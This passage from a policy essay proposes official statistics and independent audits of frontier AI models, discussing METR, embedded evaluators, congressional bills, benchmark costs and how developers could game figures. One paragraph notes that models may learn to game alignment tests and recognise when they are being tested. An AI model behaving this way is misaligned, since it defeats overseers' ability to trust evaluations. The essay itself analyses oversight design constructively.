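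OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath caused more trouble, because OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that it should have disclosed this sooner to the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

**METR** has the deepest access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. But any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a statistical agency would have to publish.

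METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though these companies give it free use of their models. Some of its money comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. It can also assess a model without its developer's permission when the weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models that involved neither developer.

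An evaluator that holds confidential information is a target for attackers. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codename (METR, 2026). In March 2026, attackers stole a key to public models and spent a large amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses (METR, 2026).

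**MLCommons** is an industry consortium whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It publishes MLPerf, a set of tests of computing speed, and AILuminate, a safety benchmark with about 12,000 public prompts and about 12,000 hidden ones. In parts of MLPerf, competitors review one another's results, and an auditor checks a few submissions, including some picked at random. This is the closest thing to random audits in AI testing. But its members fund it and help write its rules, so it isn't independent of the companies it tests.

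**Artificial Analysis** publishes its Intelligence Index and sells subscriptions and private testing, including to AI companies. Its founders told the podcast Latent Space that they use some accounts under other names, so that developers cannot give them a better version of a model than customers get. An official agency should do the same.

| Candidate | Can compel answers | Tests frontier models | Independent of developers | Independent of ministers |
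|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEA and BLS | In some surveys | No | Yes | Partly |
| CAISI | No | Yes | Mostly | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Yes | Mostly | No |
| OECD | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Epoch AI | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| METR | No | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| MLCommons | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Artificial Analysis | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

"Mostly" for CAISI, the UK institute and METR reflects their need for developers' goodwill to get access.

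### Political pressure

On 1 August 2025, BLS reported weak job growth for July and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The commissioner has a four-year term, but the law allows the president to end it early.

The revisions came from late survey responses and updated seasonal adjustments, both routine. Early AI figures would probably need larger revisions, which would give a hostile politician more to criticize. Publishing the usual size of revisions in advance would help the agency defend itself, though it might not have prevented McEntarfer's firing.

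A government can also withhold results. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement works as a licensing system in practice. If so, the government may be basing important decisions on tests that outsiders cannot check.

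A legal limit on dismissals would help only if courts enforced it. An agency can also protect its series by fixing release dates in advance, publishing its code, and depositing its data with an institution in another country. If the agency then stopped publishing, as CAISI did, someone else could continue the series.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers used to have more control over what outside reviewers published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. Stan (2026) reported on 13 October, in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they were worried about their trade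 secrets.

Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is an example of what such access can produce. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. METR spent eleven weeks on the study with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier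 rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can't judge which figure is best.

Still, reviewers with access do find errors and disagree in public. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk in question was very low but considered the report's evidence inadequate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

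Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. There are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

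In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies and financed it through a compulsory fee. A similar fee, pooled across AI developers, could pay for evaluators without letting any developer choose or dismiss its own.

OpenAI took a similar step in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

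More auditors should follow soon. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

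For statistical purposes, these auditors would have to ask every company the same questions. If one auditor counts every test of a release candidate and another counts only tests of the final version, their findings cannot go into the same average. A statistical office could write a short common questionnaire covering the number of variants tested, the benchmarks run and the results left out.

### The bills before Congress

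Voluntary access can end whenever a company chooses, so a permanent series would need a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|
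| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most direct view of unpublished tests, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

A regulator with such powers would be a poor choice to collect statistics itself. Developers would have good reason to hide bad results from an office that could block their models, and the office could not promise to use the results only for statistics. BEA avoids this problem because it receives data from the IRS, which enforces tax law, but does not pass companies' confidential answers back. An AI law could allow the same one-way flow from the regulator to a statistical office.

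### The Brookings proposal

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes official statistics of AI use. AI companies already count the tokens their models process. Under the proposal, they would report anonymised totals by industry and region, converted to a common unit, for a "Generative AI Intensity Index". The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the technical standards, and an interagency task force would govern the index. Later, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would build AI into the national accounts, the price indexes and the labour statistics.

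The index would add detail to surveys that mostly ask whether people use AI at all. In December 2025, about 18% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. A firm where one employee asked a chatbot a question counts the same in that figure as a firm that runs thousands of agents.

The proposal covers use rather than capability, but its usage totals could provide two things that adjusted AI statistics need: weights for an average over models, and a measure of exposure for some kinds of incident. Tokens are an imperfect unit for both. If models start writing answers twice as long, the index doubles even though nobody is asking for more. The index would also miss open-weight models that companies run on their own machines, unless surveys covered them.

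### The cost of fresh questions

Esposito and Zhang argue that good benchmarks become ever more expensive to maintain. A question tells strong models apart only if its difficulty θ is close to their capability c. They write its usefulness as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where φ is highest when θ equals c, and z is the question's exposure to contamination or deliberate training. As c rises, only harder questions remain useful, and fewer people can write them.

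They also argue that private companies will spend too little on benchmarks because most of the benefit goes to others. A company that captures a fifth of the benefit stops spending when its last dollar returns one dollar to the company and five to society as a whole. This is a good argument for public funding.

The evidence that costs will rise steeply is weaker. It comes from micro1, which supplies experts for AI training and evaluation and so benefits if people believe experts are scarce. The more than 1,000 professionals in its data earned on average 15–25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. These differences in pay are moderate, and they don't show how many hours a useful question will take to write. Some hard tasks are also easy to check, such as rewriting a program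 so that it passes the same tests as the original.

Leaks may be as costly as progress. When an agency tests a closed model on the developer's servers, the developer can record the questions. Suppose the agency has 1,000 questions and draws 200 at random for each test. After five tests, a developer that kept them all would have seen about

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of the pool.

Contracts can forbid developers from recording the questions, but the agency would struggle to check that they obeyed. It could instead test all new models on the same 200 fresh questions in one short period, then retire and publish those questions. If a checked question costs $2,000 (an invented figure), four rounds a year would cost 4 × 200 × 2,000 = $1.6 million. The agency would also need to keep a few questions secret and repeat them in consecutive rounds, to put the scores on the same scale.

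Staff would cost more. If each audit took as much work as METR's study at Anthropic, auditing ten developers twice a year would take 550 weeks of work, or about 12 full-time people. METR (2025) said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. An agency with a few teams funded at that level would be small compared with BLS, but it could easily need more than the $10 million a year that CAISI gets.

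### Three ways to organise the work

**One agency** could define the indicator, write the tests, audit the developers and publish the results. Its corrections would be consistent with each other, and readers would know whom to hold responsible for an error. But it would need a combination of skills that no statistical office or testing institute now has. A president who dismissed its head would also gain influence over the whole process.

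**Dividing the work between testers and a statistical office** would make better use of existing bodies. The statistical office would set the definitions, choose which releases to audit and compile the figures. CAISI, METR, Epoch AI and others would run the tests. The testers could share software, and to some extent they already do. METR (2026) reports that it has released its testing platform, Hawk, for others to use, including at least one government unit.

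If two testers sometimes ran the same model independently, the office could measure how much the choice of tester affects a score. The main weakness is that economists may miss a tester's technical mistakes, so the office would need some engineers of its own.

US aviation has separated reporting from enforcement in a similar way since 1976. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them, so the FAA pays NASA to collect the reports. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. AI developers might likewise report near misses more willingly to an office with no power over them.

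**An international body** would be harder for any one government to control. In 2013, for example, the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina for inaccurate inflation and growth figures, after its government had interfered with the statistical office. But an international body cannot compel a company to hand over its logs, and its members would have to agree on definitions and funding. Neither the OECD nor the international testing network includes China, which produces most of the strongest open-weight models. The body could test those models without permission, but it would know little about what their developers had not disclosed.

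Dividing the work looks most practical for now, with the OECD or the testing network keeping national definitions compatible. Work could then start without one strong institution in place. A private group could publish an experimental series first, and a statistical office could take it over once the methods were settled, provided the data stayed open.

### How developers would respond

Once customers, investors or regulators cared about the adjusted figure, developers would try to influence it. The simplest correction, subtracting the average excess from every reported score, could encourage exaggeration. Suppose two models would both score 80 under standard conditions, but one developer reports 80 and the other reports 88. The agency subtracts the average excess of 4 from both, which leaves the honest developer with 76 and the other with 84. The honest developer then has a strong reason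 to report 88 the next year.

Corrections based on each developer's own record are fairer, but a developer could report honestly on minor models and exaggerate about its flagship. The agency should therefore rerun every leading model. There are few enough that it would not need to sample.

Audits of logs take more work, so the agency could not do them for every release. If hiding bad results earns a developer an extra $10 million in sales and auditors check one release in five, the fine would have to exceed $50 million for the developer to lose money on average by hiding them. The statistical office could not use its confidential data to impose that fine, so a regulator would have to conduct its own investigation.

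Developers could also behave differently when they know a tester is watching. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer could similarly give the agency's account more computing power than customers get. Testing through ordinary customer accounts makes this harder.

Even if the developer is honest, the model's behaviour may make test results misleading. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game tests of their alignment. A hidden capability test would not settle this, because a model could recognise the kind of situation it is in without having seen the question.

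Influence over the choice of tests is subtler. Esposito and Zhang point out that a company can benefit by pushing to include skills where it is strong, without changing a benchmark's weights. The agency should choose the skills and weights before it sees the scores, publish its reasons and disclose every comment it receives from developers.

It should also keep some private tests out of the indicator so that it can compare the indicator with them, and resist any demand to add them to the headline figure.

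If a company's incident rate affects its insurance premium or its licence, the company has a reason to stop searching its logs, because that is the easiest way to lower the rate. The law could require a minimum amount of searching, and auditors could plant a known number of harmless test incidents to see how many the company finds. If it found 30 out of 50, the agency would know that the company's count of real incidents was probably well below the true number.
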